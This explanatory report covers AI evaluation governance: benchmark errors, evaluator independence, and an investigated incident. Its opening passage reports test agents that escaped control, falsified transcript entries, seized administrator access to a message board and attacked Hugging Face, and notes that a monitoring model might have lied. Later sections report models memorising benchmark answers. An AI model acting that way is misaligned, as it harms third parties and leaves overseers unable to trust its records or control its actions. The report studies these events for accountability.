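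The evidence still had weaknesses. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their estimates against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Some transcripts had lost activity or ended early, and agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The examples that METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler falsification. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages much, but could not rule it out.

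If a computer beyond the agents' reach had logged a hash of every message as it arrived on the message board, the investigators could have detected any later change. The log would not have exposed the falsified transcript entries, because those were false when the system first recorded them.

The investigators could not repeat the agents' behaviour either, because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. They had to rely on the records, which were too long for three people to read, so they delegated much of the work to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time. Other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied in its analysis.

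OpenAI set the investigation period to end on 13 July, which excluded the later interference with its own systems. The questions agreed at the start also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how training had produced the agents' behaviour. Before its report came out, METR had proposed that independent investigators trace such behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

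### Who answers for harm done by a test

This evaluation harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in it, whereas a wrong score harms the people who rely on it. Responsibility could be hard to assign, as in Bovens's problem of many hands, because OpenAI chose the models and the test environment, ExploitGym contained impossible tasks by mistake, and no person told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

California argues that OpenAI is responsible. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November in a state court in San Francisco and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It makes two legal claims, that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by deceiving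 the public about its safety, and that the company's practices are a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

The suit also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, the company responded to subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. METR could only request data from OpenAI, whereas a court can order the company to produce it. Other states have also sought information. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

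OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had strengthened its safeguards, notified the organisations affected, and published its own technical report and an independent one. These steps are evidence of openness after the attack, but they do not address the main allegation, that OpenAI's precautions beforehand were inadequate. METR's agreement with the company excluded that question, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

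Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct he calls risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He also wants OpenAI to repay money that people and organisations lost, and to pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total only about $200,000, but it could count them differently, for example by the number of customers misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company.

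## Finding and correcting errors in benchmarks

A benchmark is contestable if a person affected by a result can challenge it and get a reasoned answer, a correction or a withdrawal. That person might be a buyer, a rival developer or a researcher who relied on the score. A lawsuit is a slow and expensive way to challenge an evaluation, and few people would bring one over a wrong score.

Auditability gives outsiders the evidence to find errors in a benchmark, but even a fully documented benchmark lacks contestability if nobody responds to the errors they report. Anyone can inspect the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a programming test. A commenter on the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported checking all of them and finding 15 to 24% unsolvable, because the tasks were ambiguous or the tests required particular names. The commenter raised this in the benchmark's online repository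 and got no reply.

### Eight cybersecurity benchmarks

Published benchmarks can contain many errors. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* is an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions and 10 models. For each benchmark, the researchers compared the documentation with the released files on nine settings, such as the prompt, the limit on output length and the scoring rule. Of the 72 settings, the documentation left 36 undefined and did not match the released files on another eight, so an outsider could not reproduce 44 of them (61%) from the documentation alone.

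Some of the settings produced absurd scores. The SecEval benchmark limits answers to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The scoring program read stray letters in the error messages as answers and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. In another test, Google's Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were correct, and the scoring rule ignored unreadable answers, so the model scored 100% instead of 0.2%.

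The researchers then reran every model with standardised settings. Average scores rose on all eight benchmarks, by between 1.3 and 32.9 percentage points. Nine of the 10 models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. On MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer security questions, the correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. It was 0.03 on SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the others. All four models built for cybersecurity fell by three to seven places on MMLU-CS.

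The new rankings also depend on debatable choices, such as whether to give partial credit. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to grade the answers, including its own. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the other nine models on nearly all the tasks, its verdicts matched GPT-5.4's 99.6% of the time, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the results.

The audit also found mistakes in the answer keys. The researchers flagged 1,140 questions on which at least half the models with readable answers had chosen the same answer and been marked wrong. An AI checker compared the official answers to 998 of these questions with authoritative sources, and found 238 (23.8%) wrong and 653 right. In one question, about the total length of a data packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of content, the official answer was 60 instead of 52.

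The standardised runs used the original answer keys, so correcting answers did not cause the changes in scores and rankings. Corrections would probably have a smaller effect. If 23.8% of all flags were genuine errors, they would affect about 2% of the questions on AthenaBench and SecEval, the two benchmarks with the most flags. Standardising the settings raised average scores on those benchmarks by 10.3 and 32.1 points, respectively.

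### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified scores a model's bug fixes using tests that the model isn't shown. Some tests check that the fix works, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark.

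OpenAI audited the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the description did not mention. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so working repairs that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for additional behavior that the description left out. In one of these problems, the description covered one fault but the tests covered three.

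The first signs that models had been trained on some of the problems came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a setting that the description did not explain, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had information about the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers for up to 15 turns per problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one repair, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's ID.

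The two defects made each other worse, because a model that remembered the original repair could pass a test that unfairly rejected other solutions. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test during training, and on 23 February 2026 it stopped reporting the scores.

The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, whereas Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of its problems had errors. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%. *Claude Mythos system card preview* reports a score of 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the model must have passed at least 51 of the flawed problems. It may have memorised the repairs or guessed what the tests required, or OpenAI's engineers may have judged some problems too harshly. Anthropic estimated the likelihood that the model had memorised each repair and, according to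 *SWE-bench*, a summary of its analysis, concluded that contamination did not explain the improvement.

The tests can also be too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the automatic scores with software maintainers' decisions on whether they would accept the same repairs. The maintainers' scores were about 24 points lower on average, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, as they accepted only 68% of the original human repairs.

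### Who should retire a benchmark

OpenAI was well placed to find these problems because it could afford the engineers and had records of its own models' failures. It also published evidence of contamination in its own model. But OpenAI competes on the benchmark, and a company that is behind on a test gains if everyone stops using that test. OpenAI's audit covered only problems that its model had struggled with. There is no evidence that OpenAI acted to hurt a rival, but readers should not have to trust its motives.

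The decision also did not bind other developers, and Anthropic reported a score on the test in April. Buyers saw one leading developer call the test unfit while another still used it, and no neutral body had ruled on whether the test was fit for use.

OpenAI's choice of replacement is a stronger argument against leaving such decisions to a developer. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, and the next day *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* urged people not to switch. Its AI-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks found that many of the tests barely checked the required function. One test accepted only a wrong answer. To pass, a program had to answer "false" when asked whether the number 3 was absent from a list that did not contain it.

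OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, on 8 July according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). By then, leading models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and engineers working separately found 249. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

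OpenAI deserves credit for publicly reversing its advice. Any developer should be free to stop reporting a score and explain why. But the decision to retire a benchmark for everyone should belong to a maintainer that has no competing model and follows a rule written in advance.

### Errors in the audits

Auditors make mistakes too, and a faulty audit can make a bad benchmark look sound. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, examined their own work on a common type of audit. In such an audit, researchers edit a benchmark's questions and see whether the scores change when they should. A new layout or a paraphrase should make little difference, while a change to the thing being tested may reverse the correct answer. Li and colleagues summarised the results as a ratio:

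*R* = *m* / max(*f*, *w*, 0.01)

Here *m* is the average size of the change in score after edits to the thing being tested, *f* is the change after edits to format, and *w* is the change after edits to wording. A ratio well above 1 means edits to the thing being tested affect the score most. The researchers tested two small open models on 200 questions from each of five safety benchmarks, and found five kinds of failure in their own software.

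| Failure | Example from the self-audit |
|---|---|
| Edits never reach the model | The scoring program ignored every change to the answer labels on two benchmarks |
| A program cannot read the answers | It could read only 44% of one model's answers on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and marked the rest wrong |
| The scoring does not follow the benchmark's rules | On CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotyping, a 99% preference for stereotypes looked like 99% fairness |
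| The margin of error ignores pairing | Earlier software resampled the original and edited questions separately, although each edited question belongs with an original |
| The ratio does not suit the benchmark | On BBQ, a test of social bias, a fair model gives the same answer whichever group a question mentions, but this lowers the ratio |

The researchers introduced one error while repairing another. They had changed the scoring of ToxiGen, a test of whether models recognise toxic text, so that the program looked for the two possible answers among the 50 tokens the model rated most likely. Usually neither was among them, so the program chose the more common answer by default. Edits to format and wording had no effect on the score. Edits to what was being tested appeared to change it by 0.2, but only because they changed the correct answer. By the formula, *R* would be 0.2 / 0.01, or 20,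 even though the score mostly didn't depend on the model's output. The researchers noticed the error only when they inspected the model's raw probabilities.

The researchers also designed six checks that a result must pass before anyone treats it as confirmed. None of their 10 combinations of model and benchmark passed all six, but this is not evidence against the benchmarks, because two of the checks were still only proposals and no result could have passed them. One would require auditors to state how a good model should respond to the edits, and the other would require them to test every repair to the scoring software. Of the 10 combinations, two failed numerical checks, three relied on scoring methods that nobody had properly validated, and three did not suit the audit method. The remaining two, both on TruthfulQA, passed all four checks in use, with ratios of 13.0 and 8.3.

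Auditors should therefore keep the same records as the people they audit. Li and colleagues propose an entry for every error that describes its discovery, the affected results, the misleading number as a reader would have seen it, and the scores before and after the fix. It would also say whether the error arose during a repair. The cybersecurity researchers provided some of this information by releasing their code and disclosing that their AI grader had mishandled some true-or-false answers, which they corrected before calculating any scores.

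### What a correction procedure needs

A benchmark needs a public address for complaints and a named maintainer with the authority to change the benchmark. Within a set time, perhaps 30 days, the maintainer should accept a complaint, reject it with reasons or explain what it still has to check. Repairs may take longer. Complaints should include evidence, such as a correct solution that the tests reject.

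Confirmed errors belong in a public log. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its models has a simple one, added two days after publication, which lists corrections including figures with the wrong model name and a test result attributed to the wrong setting. The custodian of a benchmark with hidden questions could log an error immediately but withhold the question's text until retiring the question.

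Every score should carry the benchmark's version number. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says that the Center changed its own copy of the test to stop models from looking up solutions online, but that the official copies may remain unprotected. Two scores with the same benchmark name can therefore come from tests of different difficulty. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its website and keeps a dated list of changes with version numbers. After a major upgrade in February 2026, it re-evaluated key models and removed older results from its default graph.

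Old results need rescoring after a correction because comparing old scores with corrected ones can mislead. In the invented evaluation, removing the five broken tasks raises the first model's score from 60% to 63.2% and its rival's from 65% to 68.4%. If the maintainer rescored only the first model, the rival's lead would appear to shrink from 5 points to 1.8. A maintainer who has stored the models' answers can apply a corrected scoring rule or answer key without running the models again. A corrected prompt requires new runs, which may be impossible if a developer has withdrawn its model. In that case, the old score should stay visible under the benchmark's old version number.

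A benchmark's maintainer should state in advance what conditions would end its use. For example, the maintainer could suspend a test when its known faulty tasks outnumber the tasks that separate the leading models. SWE-bench Verified would have met this condition by February 2026, because the best score had risen by the equivalent of 30 problems in six months while at least 82 problems were flawed. This rule depends on regular audits, since nobody had counted those 82 problems before. The maintainer should also announce a retirement, explain the reasons and keep the old scores available. Arena, by contrast, quietly stopped showing models to voters.

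### The burden on unpaid authors

Many benchmarks come from academics who receive nothing for maintaining them, and a duty to do so might discourage them from publishing. Maintenance can take a lot of work. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified required at least 828 reviews by engineers, and its audit of SWE-bench Pro required 1,430. Complaints are also often wrong. The cybersecurity audit had 653 false alarms, and a developer has a commercial reason to challenge every task that its model fails. Even a widely used benchmark can be hard to keep current. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, describes SWE-bench's official leaderboard as infrequently updated.

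The duties should therefore depend on how people use the benchmark. Researchers who release a dataset could label it "unmaintained", which takes a minute and warns buyers not to rely on it. The full procedure should apply once companies advertise their scores or regulators rely on them, and the organisations that benefit should then pay for it. AI models make the first stage of checking cheaper, as the audit of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks shows, though people still have to settle disputed cases. The developers whose models the benchmark ranks have the most money for this work, so a maintainer that accepts their money needs protection from their influence.

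## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator is independent if it has no ties that give it a reason to favour or fear the developer. Being an outsider is not enough, because a consulting firm can be separate from a developer and still earn money by selling the developer's products. Evaluators can be right or wrong whether or not they are independent. Independence matters because most readers cannot repeat an evaluation and have to decide how far to trust the people who did it.

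*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a practical test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Staff write down every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would have "materially less trust in the assessment". American securities rules apply a similar test to the accountants who audit companies' finances, based on what a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude. Neither test requires proof that a tie changed a finding. Such proof is rare, because a biased evaluator can ask easier questions, stop looking sooner or describe the same result more gently without falsifying anything.

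### Five ties and their remedies

An evaluator can deal with a tie by disclosing it to readers, taking the affected person off the evaluation (recusal), or refusing to have the tie (prohibition). Recusal works when the tie belongs to one person, but if it belongs to the whole organisation, nobody is left to take over, and the evaluator has to choose between disclosure and prohibition.

A developer that pays for an evaluation can hire a different evaluator next time. The worst arrangement is a fee that depends on the result, which Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out, as do most such policies. Flat fees are safer but can still influence results. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable effectiveness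 results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Sponsors may achieve this without dishonesty, for example by comparing their drug with a weak alternative. Evaluators paid a flat fee therefore need to disclose it and fix their methods in advance. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* describes a paid assessment in which the assessors lock the scoring criteria before they see any of the system's answers.

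Grants also tie evaluators to their funders. Anthropic funds outsiders to create what it calls independent evaluations of users' wellbeing, and gives them guidance on how to make the evaluations rigorous. The guidance may be good, but a researcher who wants a second grant has a reason to build a test that the funder will like.

An evaluator who holds a developer's shares loses money if an alarming finding lowers their value. An individual can sell the shares or be recused, but an organisation should not hold them at all. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the evaluator Transluce holds no such shares, and it recuses anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, including through a spouse or dependent, from evaluating that developer's systems. A developer can also own part of an evaluator. If that stake gives the developer control, disclosing it does not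 make the evaluator independent.

Someone who hopes to work for a developer may soften criticism of it, and someone who has just left may defend a system they helped build, or resent their former employer. But former employees also know how these systems work and where problems are likely to be, so a general ban on moving between developers and evaluators would deprive evaluators of much of their expertise. Disclosing the past few years' employment is enough in most cases, but people who would be judging their own work or are discussing a job with the developer should recuse themselves.

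Evaluators of unreleased models need an invitation from the developer, and may not get another after a harsh report. METR says its need for good relationships with companies influenced the design of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any of the four could have withdrawn before approving the use of its private information, and readers would not have been told. METR also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, including its judgement that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations.

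Recusal cannot remove an evaluator's interest in being invited back by the developer, because everyone at the evaluating organisation shares it. Disclosure makes readers aware of this interest but leaves the pressure in place. The appropriate remedy is to prohibit the developer from dropping an evaluator for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

People who build and evaluate advanced AI often know one another. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Evaluators should recuse themselves when a partner, housemate or close friend works at the company being evaluated. Looser acquaintance is too common to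 require recusal, so evaluators should disclose it and have someone from outside the circle review their work.

Donors can have a stake in an evaluation's result even if they never mention it. Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all without conditions. Even if no donor makes a threat, staff can feel pressure because they know where more than a third of the money came from. Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer at the time of the gift, so its figures would omit someone who resigned in January and gave money in February, even if they still held shares. Disclosing donors' stakes would close that gap, and capping the share of income from any one company's staff would reduce the pressure.

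### The AEF-1 standard

The most detailed attempt to turn these principles into rules is *AEF-1*, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of 12 organisations. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, which published the standard on 4 December 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for evaluations presented as independent and includes a checklist. SecureBio, another member, helped write the standard and says it follows it in its own assessments. Three of the standard's clauses deal with the ties described above.

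Clause 2.2 bars the "system provider", meaning the developer, from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator. This plainly rules out a developer's subsidiary as an evaluator. It is less clear whether it rules out an evaluator that gets 40% of its income from the developer as a customer, because the developer would have great influence but may not have control.

Clause 2.3 of the AEF-1 checklist requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it, but these policies can differ widely. Transluce and METR both use the checklist, yet Transluce accepts donations from developers' employees and publishes the proportions, while METR refuses such donations.

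Clause 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Item 3 of the clause covers shares in the evaluator held by a competitor of the developer. Item 5 covers anyone working on the evaluation who "simultaneously" works for the developer or its direct competitors.

### The criticisms

The standard's main critic is Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who published two articles on the subject in late 2026. The first, from November, traces connections between AI companies, billionaires who invest in them, the charities those billionaires fund, and the Forum's members. Staff move among these groups, and Bak-Coleman asks whether readers would trust an oil-safety body with similar links to BP and Shell. After the article appeared, people involved in the Forum contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1. His reply, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026),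 examines the standard's wording.

An invented case illustrates the gaps in the AEF-1 checklist. A brother and sister found an AI company, and their father invests. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from the father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. None of the checklist's specific questions would catch any of these conflicts.

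Some of the gaps have appeared in practice. One person who worked on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No". A co-author of a Transluce report evaluating OpenAI's GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the company's own report on that model. The Frontier Risk Report credits a METR staff member who had recently moved from OpenAI, but its checklist does not mention the OpenAI job.

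The following table compares AEF-1 with stricter rules from other fields and from evaluators themselves.

| Situation | AEF-1 | A stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| A member of staff recently left the developer | The checklist asks only about current work | The journal PNAS requires authors to disclose interests from the previous 48 months |
| A member of staff is discussing a job with the developer | No specific question | American accountants must leave the audit until the talks are over |
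| A rival developer owns part of the evaluator | The evaluator must disclose the stake | American heart guidelines let a panellist with ties to a rival firm join the discussion but not vote |
| A donor works for the developer | No specific question | METR refuses the donation |

Bak-Coleman is right that the AEF-1 checklist omits past jobs and pending offers, and two more questions would cover them. Other fields have asked about past interests for years. The disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which many medical journals use, covers the previous 36 months. Bak-Coleman also complains that almost all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI and that it doesn't engage with research on conflicts of interest in other fields, which helps to explain the omission.

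Clause 2.4 of the standard does contain a general duty to disclose as well as specific questions. An evaluator who says nothing about a job offer has arguably breached that duty, even if no question on the checklist covers it. METR did disclose the job talks alongside its assessment. But the general duty relies on evaluators to judge what is relevant, and someone who wants the job is badly placed to do that.

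His broader argument, about donors and networks, is harder to turn into a rule. He identifies a real concentration of money and people but does not show that it changed any finding. If connections two or three steps removed disqualified an organisation, few people who understand the most advanced models could evaluate them. Recusal would then be useless, since the replacements would have the same connections. A better response is to bring in evaluators from other backgrounds and change where the money comes from.

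The Forum had already gone beyond AEF-1 on some points before either article appeared. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, says that leading AI companies should neither own nor govern an evaluator who works inside a developer. This closes the gap in clause 2.2 because it covers rivals as well as the company under evaluation. The letter also rules out other significant business between the evaluator and the company, and asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. But it sets no time limit for past jobs and does not mention pending offers, and nothing compels a company to follow it.

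Much of the evidence against evaluators' independence comes from their own disclosures. METR disclosed the job talks, the social ties and the influence of its relationships with companies, and Transluce published its donors' share of revenue. An organisation that disclosed nothing would look more independent. Critics and buyers should therefore question evaluators that disclose nothing, or evaluators will learn to withhold such information.

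### What the law demands of financial auditors

Medical journals handle conflicts of interest mainly through disclosure, because anyone may submit a paper and readers can weigh it against others. Investors, by contrast, usually have only one audit of a company's accounts to rely on, so American law bans many ties between auditors and their clients outright. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's independence rule, an accountant cannot audit a company in which they or their immediate family own shares. The rule also forbids fees that depend on the result and most direct business relationships with the client. A former employee of the client cannot take part in auditing any period in which they worked there.

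The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, requires the partner in charge of a company's audit to hand over to another after five years. An accounting firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm in the previous year. The Act also bars auditors from selling the same client certain other services, such as bookkeeping, because they would then be checking their own work.

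Evaluations of the most advanced models resemble audits more than journal articles because only one or two outside teams may see an unreleased model, so readers have nothing to compare their report with. Brundage (2026) points out that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than corporate accounts, consumer products or food supply chains. Accountants' rules on owning shares in a client, discussing jobs with it and doing other business with it could apply to AI evaluators almost unchanged. Requiring developers to change evaluators periodically would be harder while so few teams are qualified.

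Even under these laws, companies still pay their own auditors, though Sarbanes-Oxley moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors.

### Three hard cases

METR takes no money from AI companies and is funded by donations and a little government income, so it looks independent if payment is the test. But developers give it what it calls "significant free tokens", or free use of their models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. These tokens are worth money, and a developer could stop providing them. METR depends on them less than it would on a salary, because it could pay for commercial access if it had to, but its reports would be easier to judge if they stated the tokens' value at list price. A public fund could also buy the tokens. Refusing payment doesn't reduce METR's need for access or its social ties, which are more serious threats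 to its independence.

An independent evaluator should have no tie that gives it a reason to favour, fear or harm the developer. Goodfire's case shows why the definition has to cover more than favouritism. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would assess its systems from the inside. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, that gives Goodfire a possible reason to be too harsh on OpenAI, though no obvious reason to favour it.

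Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A small stake without a board seat calls for disclosing its size and any attached rights. Goodfire could then still gather evidence, while an evaluator without ties to a rival reached the overall verdict, much as the heart guidelines separate discussion from voting. A controlling stake would call for barring Goodfire from the evaluation. Goodfire may also want OpenAI to invite it back, which would give it a reason to favor OpenAI, and outsiders cannot tell which pressure is stronger.

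Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It lists METR, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture among Anthropic's evaluators. Accenture is the clearest problem because it and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell AI services to large businesses, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff.

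Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year, so it hardly depends on Anthropic and could pass Anthropic's test. But it profits when customers trust Claude, and a damaging report about Claude would make Accenture's services harder to sell. The Forum's letter would exclude Accenture if the partnership is still significant, and the accountants' rule on business relationships would probably do the same. A separate evaluation team within the firm would help a little, though its managers would still answer to executives who gain from the partnership. Accenture could reasonably help a developer test its safeguards, as long as nobody called the result independent.

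### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Most arguments about independence rest on cases like these, in which nobody knows what an evaluator without the tie would have found. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a field experiment on pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat that provided the missing comparison.

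Gujarat required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as developers do with many AI evaluators. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator and 473 plants for two years. They randomly selected 233 plants for a new system and left the rest with the old one. The new system had four parts:

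1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
3. Independent technical staff made back-checks, which means that they returned to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

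The researchers also had staff take measurements at plants under the old system to check its auditors' reports. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, or fine dust, but 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, a pattern that honest measurement would not produce. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not.

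Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between plants), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character or skill.

### How the incentives work

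A simple calculation shows why the researchers combined several changes. Suppose that future work from a client is worth *V* to an auditor, and that an honest but unwelcome report raises the chance of losing it by *d*. Honesty then has an expected cost of *d* × *V*. If back-checks catch a false report with probability *c*, and being caught costs the auditor *L*, then lying has an expected cost of *c* × *L*. An auditor who cares only about money will be honest if

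*c* × *L* > *d* × *V*

In an invented example, a developer's future work is worth $2 million to an AI evaluator, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing it from 10% to 40%. Reporting honestly then costs the evaluator an expected $600,000 (0.3 × $2 million). If back-checks would catch one false report in five, the penalty would have to exceed $3 million to outweigh this, which few small nonprofits could pay. Random assignment and central payment instead reduce what the evaluator loses by being honest. If the developer has no say in who gets the next job, a harsh report no longer affects the evaluator's chance of getting it, and even a modest penalty is enough.

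### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat experiment's strongest lesson for AI concerns who selects the evaluator. The auditors were formally qualified outsiders, yet their reporting was badly wrong while clients chose and paid them. Qualifications and published policies may not be enough for AI evaluators either. The experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. An AI scheme that copied only central payment might achieve much less.

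Back-checks would work well for benchmark scores. A second team could take a random sample of tasks from the preserved records, score the answers again, and rerun some of the tasks on the same model version. Back-checks would work less well for a judgement that a model poses a low risk of catastrophe. Honest experts can disagree about a risk that has never materialised, and a second team can't settle the disagreement by measuring again, as an inspector can with a dust reading. The second team could still check whether the first had left out evidence.

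Random assignment needs a large pool of auditors. Gujarat had many firms that could measure chimney smoke, but only a handful of organisations can examine an unreleased AI model. If three evaluators share the work, each will soon be assigned to the same developer again, and all three may have friends there. Some also specialise, so a random draw could send biologists to assess hacking risks. A workable version would draw at random within each specialism. This would prevent developers from choosing their evaluators, but it would not remove social ties.

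The most important difference is legal. A Gujarat plant had to accept an audit, and the regulator could close the plant for serious violations. Most AI developers can refuse an evaluator they dislike, which would restore the pressure that random assignment is meant to remove. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of other governments want to make AI audits mandatory. If they let developers choose their auditors, they may reproduce Gujarat's old system, in which every plant was audited but most violations went unreported.

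### Four ways to pay for evaluations

Evaluators can raise money most easily by charging developers. These fees grow with the number of models, and they come from the companies that create the need for testing. Apollo Research argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, and it asks its clients for market rates. It refuses grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This keeps the payment visible and limited to the work, but the client can still hire another evaluator. Arena has the same weakness because its customers include the developers it ranks, as did FrontierMath, whose funder also owned the problems.

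A pooled levy would still use the industry's money but would break the link between individual developers and their evaluators. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for an AI Assessment Fund that leading companies would pay into. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association that several of those companies founded, should bring the founding members together and provide the first money. That would be quick to arrange, but the companies share an interest in lenient evaluations, and their own association would be helping to set up the fund. A levy set by law and managed by a body outside the industry would be closer to the Gujarat system. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a single institution to handle funding, independence and accreditation.

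Philanthropy has paid for much of the field so far. It allowed METR to refuse money from AI companies and can support research that no developer would commission. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million in 2025 for work on evaluating AI capabilities. But Tech Policy Press's contributors call philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and donors who became rich from technology may have money in the companies being evaluated. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Those donors no longer profit personally, but a charity that holds shares in a developer still has more to give away if the developer prospers.

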